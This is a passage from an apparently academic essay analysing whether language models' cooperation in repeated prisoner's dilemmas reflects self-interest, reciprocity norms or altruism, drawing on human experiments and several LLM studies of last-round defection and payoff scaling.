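A sharp fall in cooperation is more informative, because neither ignorance of δ nor a rule that doesn't refer to δ can produce it. In the tests that varied a stated δ, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell sharply across the threshold. But the prompt told the model to maximise its score, so the result is limited evidence about its own inclinations. In a separate test with an unspecified match length, Pal and colleagues found that the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switch to defecting in the first round in all 50 calls, while GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate. Gemini 2.5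 Flash may have defected at δ = 0.25 because it competently pursued the goal it had been given. A model that cooperates at that δ under the same instruction has either set the goal aside or failed to see what it requires.

The value of δ at which cooperation falls matters as much as the size of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell somewhere between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.25, an interval that contains the thresholds for both pure self-interest and modest concern for the partner. Testing at δ = 0.45 would help to separate the two. At that value, self-interested players cannot sustain steady cooperation, but if both players put a weight of 0.2 on the other's points, Grim is both an equilibrium and risk-dominant. Testing at δ = 0.10 as well would rule out turn-taking, so any remaining cooperation would have to come from strong concern for the partner, a fixed rule or a misunderstanding.

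## Announcing the final round

In the tests that varied δ, a model had to judge how much an uncertain future was worth, and GPT-4o mini may have misjudged it. Announcing the number of rounds makes the problem easier, at least at the end of the match. A self-interested player should defect in the last round, whereas a player with a rule against defecting on a cooperator should keep cooperating if its partner has cooperated.

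### Backward induction, one round at a time

In a match of exactly ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in round 10 earns more whatever the partner does. A self-interested player therefore doesn't need to guess the partner's move.

In round 9, defecting still earns more immediately, but the partner might respond by defecting in round 10. The player can ignore that risk only if it believes the partner will defect in round 10 anyway, as a self-interested partner who understands the game would. In round 8, the player must also believe that the partner will defect in round 9 because the partner expects the player to defect in round 10. Each earlier round adds another layer, so the argument for defecting in round 1 needs nine layers of belief about the other player's self-interest and reasoning.

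Cooperation in round 5 is therefore weak evidence about motive. A self-interested model might cooperate there because it does not reason ahead to round 10, or because it doubts that its partner does. Neither explanation applies in round 10 itself, where the player only has to notice that the match is ending and compare the payoffs, 5 with 3 and 1 with 0.

### Cooperating for the sake of a reputation

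Even a small doubt about the partner can make early cooperation profitable. Suppose that a self-interested player thinks its partner either plays Grim to the very end or always defects. If it cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10, it earns 3 + 5 = 8 points against Grim and 0 + 1 = 1 against Always Defect. If it defects in both rounds, it earns 6 and 2. Cooperating in round 9 thus gains 2 points or loses 1, and is worthwhile if the partner has at least a one in three chance of playing Grim. With n rounds left, the required probability is 1/(2n − 1):

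| Rounds left, including the current one | Probability of Grim needed to make cooperating now worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | No probability is high enough |

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that such doubts can sustain cooperation between two self-interested players. One player only has to think that the other might be committed to Tit-for-Tat. The other then has a reason to act as if it were, because an early defection would reveal that it is not and end its partner's cooperation. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that is the same for any match length, so the two cooperate for most of a long match. But this motive disappears in the last round, when a reputation has no further use.

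Last-round cooperation is therefore good evidence against pure self-interest if the player understands the game. Last-round defection is weaker evidence for self-interest, because a player with other motives may defect if it expects its partner to. For example, Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's weights as 0.61 for guilt and 0.04 for envy. A player with these weights would rather cooperate with a cooperator, because it values mutual cooperation at 3 and exploiting its partner at 1.95. But it would rather defect against a defector, because it values mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at −0.2. It should cooperate in the last round only if its partner has at least a 53% chance of cooperating. Even a partner who has cooperated nine times may fall short of that, because it might just have been building a reputation.

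The rule against defecting on a cooperator also permits defecting in the last round if the partner defected in round 9, so the last-round cooperation rate is easiest to interpret when the partner has cooperated up to that point.

### How people behave near the end

*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) tested whether altruism or reputation better explains human cooperation. Some people played a series of single-round games, each against a new partner, and others played ten-round matches. Concern for reputation can matter only in the longer matches, while altruism should matter in both. The payoffs were T = 1,000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0. Exploiting a cooperator raised a player's payoff by 200 and lowered the partner's by 800, so a weight of 0.25 on the partner's payoff was enough to remove the temptation.

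About a fifth of choices were still cooperative in the later single-round games, where reputation could not have been the reason. In the ten-round matches, people cooperated much more in the early rounds and less as the end approached. Altruism alone does not predict this decline, because an altruist has as much reason to help in round 10 as in round 1. Cooper and colleagues concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain the results. The same comparison is useful for a model, since its cooperation rate in single-round games shows how often it cooperates when no future reward is possible.

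Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with matches of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the easier version of the game, T was 63 and S was 22. In the harder version, T was 87 and S was 5. Backward induction predicts defection in every round of all four treatments, but the belief needed to try Grim differs greatly:

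| | Four rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier payoffs** | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| **Harder payoffs** | 1.00 | 0.41 |

People's initial cooperation depended on the size of this basin of attraction, much as it does in matches with a random end. With experience, they settled on cooperate-until strategies, and cooperation broke down in earlier rounds. Embrey and colleagues found this unravelling under every combination of payoffs and length, although it could be slow. This suggests that people learn over many matches to defect a little sooner than their partners, instead of working backwards from the end before they start.

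A model that starts each match with an empty context cannot learn this way. If it still cooperates in rounds 7 and 8, it resembles an inexperienced person, which is no sign of a norm. The last round is a fairer comparison because a player needs no experience to see the reason to defect there. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that human cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10% and 20%.

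### Asking the same player about both endings

When average cooperation falls in the last round, some people may have stopped cooperating because no rounds remained, and others because their partner had just defected. The average alone does not show who stopped for which reason. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-Strategic Cooperation*, separated the two reasons using a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The match had a known chance of ending, and each subject made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it was not.

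Both choices came from the same person at the same point in the match, so the partner's past behaviour could not explain a difference between them. The second player was also responding to a known move and did not have to guess whether the partner would cooperate. Reuben and Suetens could then sort people into four types by their responses:

| | Partner cooperates, more rounds follow | Partner cooperates, last round | Partner defects |
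|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation-builder** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Strong reciprocator** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Unconditional defector** | Defect | Defect | Defect |

In both subject pools, the most common motive for cooperation was strategic. The share of the last-round decline in cooperation caused by these strategic cooperators depended on how profitable cooperation was.

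The method suits language models even better than people. A person who answers both questions side by side can see what the experimenter is comparing and may try to be consistent. With a model, the experimenter can ask each question in a separate call, so neither call contains any sign of the other version. The two prompts can describe the payoffs, the history and the partner's move in identical words and differ only in the sentence about the ending.

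If a model cooperates in 50 of 50 calls when more rounds follow and in 0 of 50 when the round is the last, it acts like a reputation-builder. If it cooperates in all 100 calls, self-interest is a poor explanation, provided that the model understood the announcement. Intermediate results are harder to interpret because each call shows how the model answers only one version of the question. A last-round cooperation rate of 60% could mean that the model acts as a strong reciprocator in 60% of its runs and as a reputation-builder in the rest, or that it chooses at random whenever a match is about to end.

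Last-round defection is much better evidence of self-interest in a sequential game where the prompt states that the partner has already cooperated. If both players move at the same time, a model with strong guilt may defect only because it expects its partner to.

### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

Affonso's study is the largest test of how models behave at a known end. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompt stated the total number of rounds, the current round and everything that had happened so far, and it used neutral letters for the two options. The temperature was 1.0. The table shows how often selected models cooperated in the first round and the last two:

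| | Matches | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
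| **GPT-5 Nano** | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

According to a supplementary note to the study, the smallest samples had 7 matches per model. But the percentages fit the larger sample sizes in the table, which come from another part of the paper. For instance, 56.9% is 41 out of 72, and no whole number out of 7 gives that percentage.

For these rates, Affonso pooled four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games, including three public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and a game in which they harvest a common resource. The temptation to defect varies even among the four prisoner's dilemmas, where exploiting a cooperator in the last round gains from 1 to 4 points, depending on the version. A 57% cooperation rate could therefore combine near-complete cooperation in some games with much less in others.

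The choice of partners matters even more. Every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against programmed strategies, with one match for each combination of game and strategy. The 13 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma included Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, but also Always Defect and one that chose at random. A strong reciprocator would retaliate against some of these partners and so cooperate in far fewer than 100% of last rounds.

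Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Its last-round rate may therefore come from cooperating with almost all the partners who had cooperated and retaliating against the others, rather than from defecting on 43% of cooperative partners.

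The change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative because it compares the same matches. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 matches in round 9 and 41 in round 10, and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 53 in both rounds. Unless their partners became more cooperative just before the end, neither model treated the last round differently. Strong reciprocators would behave this way, and the models' low cooperation after a defection is evidence against unconditional altruism.

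Opus 4.6 cooperated in only about 8 of the 179 cases where its partner had defected in the previous round. Yet in Affonso's example of its reasoning, the model writes that it will cooperate despite such a defection.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may have become a "terminal value" for the Claude models, meaning that they value it for itself and not for future points. The abstract attributes this pattern to Anthropic's frontier models in general, but Sonnet 4.5 is one of them and cooperated only half as often in round 10 as in round 9. Its behaviour looks like a mixture of reciprocity and reputation-building. Affonso also acknowledges that the Claude models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction. But defecting in round 10 takes no backward induction, so the real doubt is whether they compared the payoffs for that round at all.

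Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest reputation-builder in the study. It cooperated in 33 of 61 matches in round 9 and in none in round 10, so its true last-round cooperation rate under these conditions is unlikely to exceed about 5%. Many of its partners must still have been cooperative, since Tit-for-Tat and Grim never defect first and Always Cooperate never defects. A fixed rule against defecting on a cooperator would have kept Gemini cooperating with these partners, so the result is strong evidence that Gemini does not follow such a rule. The result does not entirely rule out guilt, because Gemini chose at the same time as its partner and could have expected the partner to defect in the last round.

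Affonso relates Gemini's pattern to the theory of Kreps and colleagues. As the theory would suggest, the model's written reasoning referred often to trust and reputation through round 9, and then to strategy and defection in round 10. But Gemini's behavior fits the theory only loosely. When two self-interested players are building reputations, cooperation should become less reliable as the end approaches, because each has a growing reason to defect first. Gemini cooperated at the same rate in rounds 8 and 9, more like a player confident that its partner would reciprocate to the end. Against Tit-for-Tat with the usual payoffs, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, 2 more than cooperating throughout.

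GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Backward induction predicts this between self-interested players, but the model may not have reasoned that way. It cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated, when cooperating would often have earned it more points. Always defecting against Tit-for-Tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, less than half of the 32 available. A self-interested player who thought there was even a 10% chance that its partner was playing Grim would have cooperated in the first round. Affonso suggests that GPT-5 Nano treated each round as a separate decision, which would explain why it neither built a reputation nor responded to one.

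### Last rounds against cooperative partners

Pal and colleagues avoid the problem of mixed partners in their ten-round matches. They paired each of five models with a copy of itself and with each of the others, and ran one match for each of the 15 pairings. The only thing that varied was the prompt, which included either the sentence "The interaction lasts 10 rounds" or one that said it would last at least 10.

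GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its matches with an announced end. There were no other defections, so every last-round choice followed nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

GPT-5 played like a reputation-builder. It defected in round 10 against each of the other four models, earning 32 points to its partner's 27. When it played its own copy, both defected in round 10 and earned 28 each. If GPT-5 had expected this, self-interest would have led it to defect in round 9 too, so either it expected its partner to cooperate to the end or it reasoned back only one step.

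The cooperation of the other four models is harder to interpret. Pal and colleagues say these models were told that the current round was the final one, but the prompts only implied this. They gave the length of the match near the beginning and the number of the current round after the full history. A model had to combine these to infer that round 10 was the last. The sample was also small, with six last-round choices per model, all made at settings that keep output nearly constant.

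A separate test helps with the interpretation. Pal and colleagues gave the same models a single-round game with the same payoffs and added that there would be no further interaction with the other agent:

| | Cooperation in a single-round game | Cooperation in round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 of 50 | Always |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 8 of 50 | Always |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 of 50 | Always |
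| **GPT-5** | 0 of 50 | Never |
| **Llama 3.3** | 50 of 50 | Always |

A self-interested player who understands both prompts faces the same problem in the last round as in the single-round game. GPT-5 treated the two alike, but Claude and GPT-4o always defected in one and always cooperated in the other. Strong concern for the partner's points does not explain this difference, since it would have led them to cooperate in both.

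A norm of reciprocity can explain defecting in a single-round game but cooperating in round 10. The partner in a single-round game has not yet cooperated, so defecting breaks no rule, whereas defecting in round 10 would betray a partner who has cooperated nine times. Guilt combined with a change in expectations can also explain it. A player who suspects a stranger of planning to defect may protect itself in a single round but trust the same partner after nine rounds of cooperation. Claude and GPT-4o may also have overlooked the end of the match and continued the pattern in the history.

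An experimenter could test this last possibility by adding the sentence about no further interaction to the round 10 prompt. If Claude then defected, it probably cooperated earlier because it overlooked the ending. If it still cooperated, a norm or guilt would be the better explanation. Llama cooperated in both situations, so we can't tell from its results whether it follows a norm, cares strongly about its partner or misunderstands the incentives.

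### Responding to the type of ending

A model might also respond to the announcement without working out what it means for any particular round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that smaller models do this. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public goods game with groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the other three together gained 1.2. A self-interested player should contribute nothing in the last round, whatever the others do.

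People in the same game contributed about 0.9 tokens less with each round. The models' contributions, averaged over the settings tested, rose slightly over the rounds at every model size. Teo then changed what the prompt said about when the game would end. The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known length. Smaller models, and versions without instruction training, contributed about the same under both descriptions. When the prompt identified the last round, the large instruction-trained model contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise.

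Teo's explanation draws on level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they take in reasoning about others. On this account, the model recognises the type of game from the prompt and recalls a level of cooperation associated with it. It then keeps to that level without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the final round. The claim is about behaviour, since the study did not examine the models' internal computation.

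A norm could explain part of the result. When Teo told the large model how much the others would contribute on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them. A player who matches others has no reason to stop in the last round if the others are still contributing. But a fixed norm of matching does not explain why the model contributed more when the game's length was uncertain. Self-interest could explain that difference, but a self-interested player would also contribute less in the last round. Teo's account explains both findings, although it is based on one model family and a game other than the prisoner's dilemma.

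If Teo is right, comparing average cooperation under random and announced endings could mislead. On that comparison, the large Qwen model would seem to respond to future rewards, because it cooperated more when the ending was random. Only its behaviour in the last round casts doubt on this reading.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* supports the same caution, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation in a single round depended on how the prompt described the ending. Comparing rounds within a match of announced length avoids this problem because the description stays the same throughout.

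Teo suggests that larger models may be capable of backward induction, because Affonso found that some of them defect in the last round. But defecting only in round 10 requires just one comparison of payoffs. A model that reasoned further back should start defecting by round 9 when it expects a self-interested partner. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation did not fall between rounds 8 and 9, and GPT-5 never defected before round 10, even against a copy of itself. Both recognised that the last round was different, which the large Qwen model apparently did not.

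### An ending the players did not know about

This reasoning applies only if the players know when the match will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that they overlooked this in the first version of their paper. Seven models had played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs and exchanged messages during the matches. In the first version, they wrote that matches varied between 7 and 15 rounds and that the players knew the upper limit, and they compared the models' steady cooperation with the prediction from backward induction.

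When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the software and transcripts, they found that every match had lasted exactly 15 rounds. The prompts had given the number of the current round but no information about when the match would end, so, judging from the prompts, many more rounds could have followed round 15. Self-interested players who expect a match to continue can sustain conditional cooperation, so cooperating in round 15 was consistent with self-interest. The corrected version withdraws the comparison with backward induction.

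The audit also found an error that could have produced a false endgame effect. The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the small units of text that models process. Some models used all of these tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned 1,498 empty answers out of 1,920.

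When these answers were counted as defections, cooperation appeared to fall to 76%. Among valid answers, it was 94.5% in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. Most of the apparent decline came from Kimi K2's missing answers. In a match with an announced end, the same error could easily look like a self-interested model defecting as the last round approached. Recording empty answers as missing prevents this error, as does setting the token limit high enough for the model to finish its reasoning in the last round, when the history in the prompt is longest.

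## Varying the payoffs

Some models react to how a prompt describes the end of a match, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so a change in cooperation may come from the wording. If an experimenter keeps the ending fixed and changes the payoffs, only a few numbers in the prompt differ between cells. Payoff changes can also separate strong concern for the partner's points from a rule against defecting on a cooperator, which changes in δ cannot do.

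### Which payoffs move which threshold

The table starts from the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and makes one change at a time. The thresholds are for a self-interested player.

| Change | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| T falls to 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| R rises to 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| P rises to 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| S falls to −5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
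| All payoffs multiplied by 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 added to all payoffs | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Changing T, R or P moves both thresholds. For example, at δ = 0.55, raising P from 1 to 2 eliminates every equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round. Dal Bó and Fréchette moved the thresholds by varying R in their experiment with student participants.

Lowering S moves only the risk-dominance threshold, so a model that then opens with cooperation less often is probably wary of its partner. S is also useful when the partner has already cooperated and no rounds remain. The player then gets 3 for cooperating or 5 for defecting, and S affects only the partner, who receives it if the player defects. A self-interested player would defect at any S. A player who puts a weight of 0.2 on the partner's points would defect at S = 0 but cooperate at S = −15. A model whose choice here depends on S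 is taking the partner's loss into account.

The last two changes in the table don't affect either threshold, so they can serve as a placebo. If a model responds to them, something other than the incentives is causing the response, and the same factor could also explain the model's response to a change in T, R or P.

### Generosity and cooperation in a noisy game

The human study closest to the question of motive is *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014), which varied the payoffs and measured generosity separately. Its 278 participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Defecting cost nothing and gave the partner nothing. Thirty units were worth a dollar.

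After each round, the match continued with probability δ = 7/8. In each round, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

Dreber and colleagues report, from their earlier analysis of the same experiment, that Always Defect is the only equilibrium at the lowest ratio. The errors must be responsible, because without them the equilibrium threshold would be the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.67 at that ratio and well below 7/8. In a game without errors, a player who defected on a Grim partner would save 2 units and then lose 1 unit in each of the seven further rounds it could expect. With errors, two players who intend to cooperate get through a round without a defection only 77% of the time, so punishment will probably begin soon whatever they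 do. A player who intends to defect now therefore saves 1.5 units on average and loses only about 1.3 later. By this calculation, Grim can be an equilibrium only if the ratio is at least about 1.57.

The other three ratios allow equilibria that begin with cooperation. The table shows the estimated share of Always Defect in the last four matches of each session. It also shows how many units Always Defect and the best strategy that opens with cooperation would each earn on average against the observed mix of players.

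| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Threshold without errors | Share of Always Defect | Earnings of Always Defect | Earnings of the best cooperative strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.67 | 0.29 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.17 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| **2.5** | 0.40 | 0.14 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| **4** | 0.25 | 0.23 | 21.0 | 29.7 |

After the matches, participants in most sessions played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger whom the experimenters would recruit later. The stranger could not repay them, so they had no financial reason to give. Of these participants, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Giving did not differ significantly between the treatments, although cooperation did.

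At the ratio of 1.5, people who gave money cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing (p = 0.045). In the other treatments, the estimated difference was 4 points and not significant. Dreber and colleagues also used SFEM with 11 candidate strategies to estimate strategy shares, which followed the same pattern. People who gave nothing were more likely to play Always Defect at the ratio of 1.5 (p = 0.016) but, if anything, less likely to play it at the higher ratios (p = 0.059).

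We would expect this from a population with mixed motives. Generosity predicts little when cooperation is in a player's own interest, because selfish people then have a reason to cooperate too. It predicts more when only generous people have a reason to cooperate.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the summary suggests. Only 72 participants, in three sessions, played at the lowest ratio. When Dreber and colleagues used the amount given instead of whether a person gave, the relation with cooperation weakened (p = 0.086). Giving predicted opening moves at the lowest ratio only after they controlled for characteristics such as age and gender, and the difference in this relation between treatments was significant only with the same controls.

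### Could inequity aversion or altruism explain the strategies?

Dreber and colleagues also asked which preferences would lead players to choose the observed strategies. They first tried Fehr and Schmidt's model with a guilt weight of 0.6 and an envy weight of 2, applied to the two players' totals for the whole match. At the ratio of 1.5, a player with these weights would do best with Always Defect, just like a selfish player, so the model can't explain why many people cooperated there. At the higher ratios, the same player would do best by opening with defection and then copying the partner, but no more than 5% of people played that way. Lenient strategies, which wait for two or three defections before punishing, also scored poorly under the model, although they were popular and earned a lot of money.

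Simple altruism did better at the lowest ratio. A weight of 0.22 on the partner's earnings made the common cooperative and uncooperative strategies about equally attractive, in line with how often people played them. But the same weight predicts too much cooperation at the ratio of 4. At that ratio, when a player exploits a cooperator, the player gains 2 units and the partner loses 8, so a weight of 0.25 is enough to remove the temptation. With a weight of 0.22, the best strategies were Always Cooperate and a version of Tit-for-Tat that defects only after three defections in a row, but their estimated shares were only 0.06 and 0.09.

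Self-interest doesn't fully explain behavior at the high ratios either, because 14% to 23% of people always defected even though it cost them money. Dreber and colleagues think these players had not learned how others would respond to cooperation, which a player can't learn by always defecting.

In a questionnaire, participants rated how well different reasons explained their cooperation. Whatever had happened in the previous round, most rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, not upsetting them or doing the morally right thing. Those who gave more weight to long-run points also cooperated more, even at the ratio of 1.5 (p = 0.009), where always defecting earned the most. Some of the cooperation in that treatment may therefore have come from people who wrongly thought it would earn them more. Without the errors, cooperation would have been an equilibrium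 there, so the mistake would have been easy to make. People in that treatment opened with cooperation in 54% of the late matches, far more often than Dal Bó and Fréchette's students did below their threshold.

Dreber and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximise their long-run payoff, and that social preferences matter chiefly when the payoffs do not support cooperation. They acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out more complex motives such as reciprocity. This gap matters here because giving money to a stranger measures concern for another person's welfare, and someone could give nothing yet still refuse to defect on a cooperator. In the questionnaire, "the morally right thing" predicted cooperation only at the higher ratios, where self-interest also supported it.

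### Raising the cost of cooperation

Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs for their five language models in a similar way. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 10 points, and cooperating with a defector always gave 0. Mutual defection gave each player x points and defecting against a cooperator gave 10 + x, with x rising from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. Defecting therefore raises a player's own score by x and lowers the partner's score by 10, whatever the partner does.

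The equilibrium threshold is x/10 and the risk-dominance threshold 2x/(10 + x). The table also gives the weights that would remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator in a single round:

| x | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Weight on the partner's points | Guilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| **5** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **8** | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
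| **10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An advantage of these payoffs over the usual ones is that self-interested players need δ to be at least x/10 for turn-taking as well as for steady cooperation, so any cell where they cannot sustain steady cooperation also rules out turn-taking.

But the prompt mentioned only "several rounds" and stated no δ, so we can't tell at which x a self-interested model should have stopped cooperating. If a model read the phrase as three rounds on average, δ would be 0.67 and cooperation would stop being an equilibrium between x = 6 and x = 7. With an average of ten rounds, cooperation could be an equilibrium up to x = 9.

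The five models changed their strategies as follows:

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Forgiver | Forgiver up to x = 9, Tit-for-Tat at x = 10 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim, but opening with defection |
| **GPT-4o** | Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Grim |
| **GPT-5** | Forgiver | Less cooperation, close to Always Defect at very high cost |
| **Llama 3.3** | Always Cooperate at x = 0 | Full cooperation in the first round and after mutual cooperation, less after mutual defection |

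GPT-5 changed the most. It almost always opened with cooperation when Pal and colleagues varied the stopping chance, but it came close to defecting in every situation once the cost was high enough. A fixed rule against defecting on a cooperator would have prevented this, as would a guilt weight above 0.5. Concern for the partner's points is still possible, because an altruist whose weight on those points is below x/10 is also tempted to exploit a cooperator.

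Gemini's high-cost strategy cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. Because it opens with defection, such a round can't occur in a match without errors, and the strategy plays exactly like Always Defect. Gemini still said it would cooperate when the prompt described a round of mutual cooperation. An experimenter who only watched matches would miss that answer.

GPT-4o's switch is compatible with self-interest. Win-Stay Lose-Shift answers a defection with one round of mutual defection before it returns to cooperation, so the offender gains x points and then loses 10 − x. That deters exploitation only up to x = 5. Grim punishes a defection permanently, so it can support cooperation at higher values of x. Pal and colleagues found that most of the models' strategies were cooperative equilibria only up to x = 5, even when the chance of stopping was at most 1%, while GPT-4o's remained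 one for most values of x. They tested whether a strategy is an equilibrium, which does not show how the model arrived at it.

Claude's answers at x = 10 are the hardest to reconcile with self-interest. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player 10, so a player can gain nothing by cooperating, however long the match lasts. Claude still played Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then with any partner who had cooperated in the previous round. Either a norm or guilt would explain this. Claude may instead have reproduced a well-known strategy without comparing the payoffs, but the payoffs had some influence. Unlike Forgiver, Tit-for-Tat does not try to escape from mutual defection, and a player has no reason to escape from it at x = 10.

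### Multiplying every payoff

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran a placebo test on six models. They used the story of the two prisoners in their prompt and gave the payoffs as penalties for each player to minimise: 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. They multiplied these penalties by ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000.

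Two copies of the same model played each match, which had an announced length of ten rounds. The experiment used five languages, and a sentence in each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. Each model played 2,000 matches. The table gives cooperation rates at five of the ten scales, and the range over all ten in percentage points:

| | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Range |
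|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 63.6 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 24.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.1% | 8.1 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 64.1% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 7.2 |

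All six models failed the placebo test statistically, because their cooperation rates varied more than chance would explain (p < 0.002 for each), but the size of the variation differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate changed by 8 points over a 100,000-fold change in the payoffs, while Grok's rate in English rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at × 10.

An earlier version of the study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at three payoff scales. It reported that higher stakes made language models more cooperative and attributed this partly to alignment training. The larger experiment does not support such a general claim. As the stakes increased, cooperation rates rose in some models and fell in others, and the average effect of scale was no longer significant once Huynh and colleagues left out Grok (p = 0.33).

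A norm that imposes a fixed penalty for defecting could explain why a player responds to the scale of the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, a penalty of 2 points removes the temptation to defect. If all payoffs are ten times larger, defecting against a cooperator earns 20 points more than cooperating, and the same penalty hardly matters. A player with such a norm should therefore cooperate less as the stakes rise, but Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. Adding a constant to every payoff is a stricter placebo than multiplying, because it leaves every gain and loss the same size and should not affect even a player with a fixed penalty.

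Huynh and colleagues suggest other explanations. Fractional payoffs are rare in text, and models may process them differently. The story and the personality description stay the same as the payoffs grow, so their relative influence may change. The models may also have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes, or their developers may have introduced the sensitivity during training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

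The personality descriptions sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. At the two smallest scales, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, and the difference was small for GPT-5.4 Nano. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale. Qwen cooperated 80% of the time when called selfish and 7% when called cooperative. Huynh and colleagues think Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. Qwen's steady average near 44% combines two very different rates, so it isn't evidence of a moderate inclination to cooperate.

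### Strategy labels under the placebo

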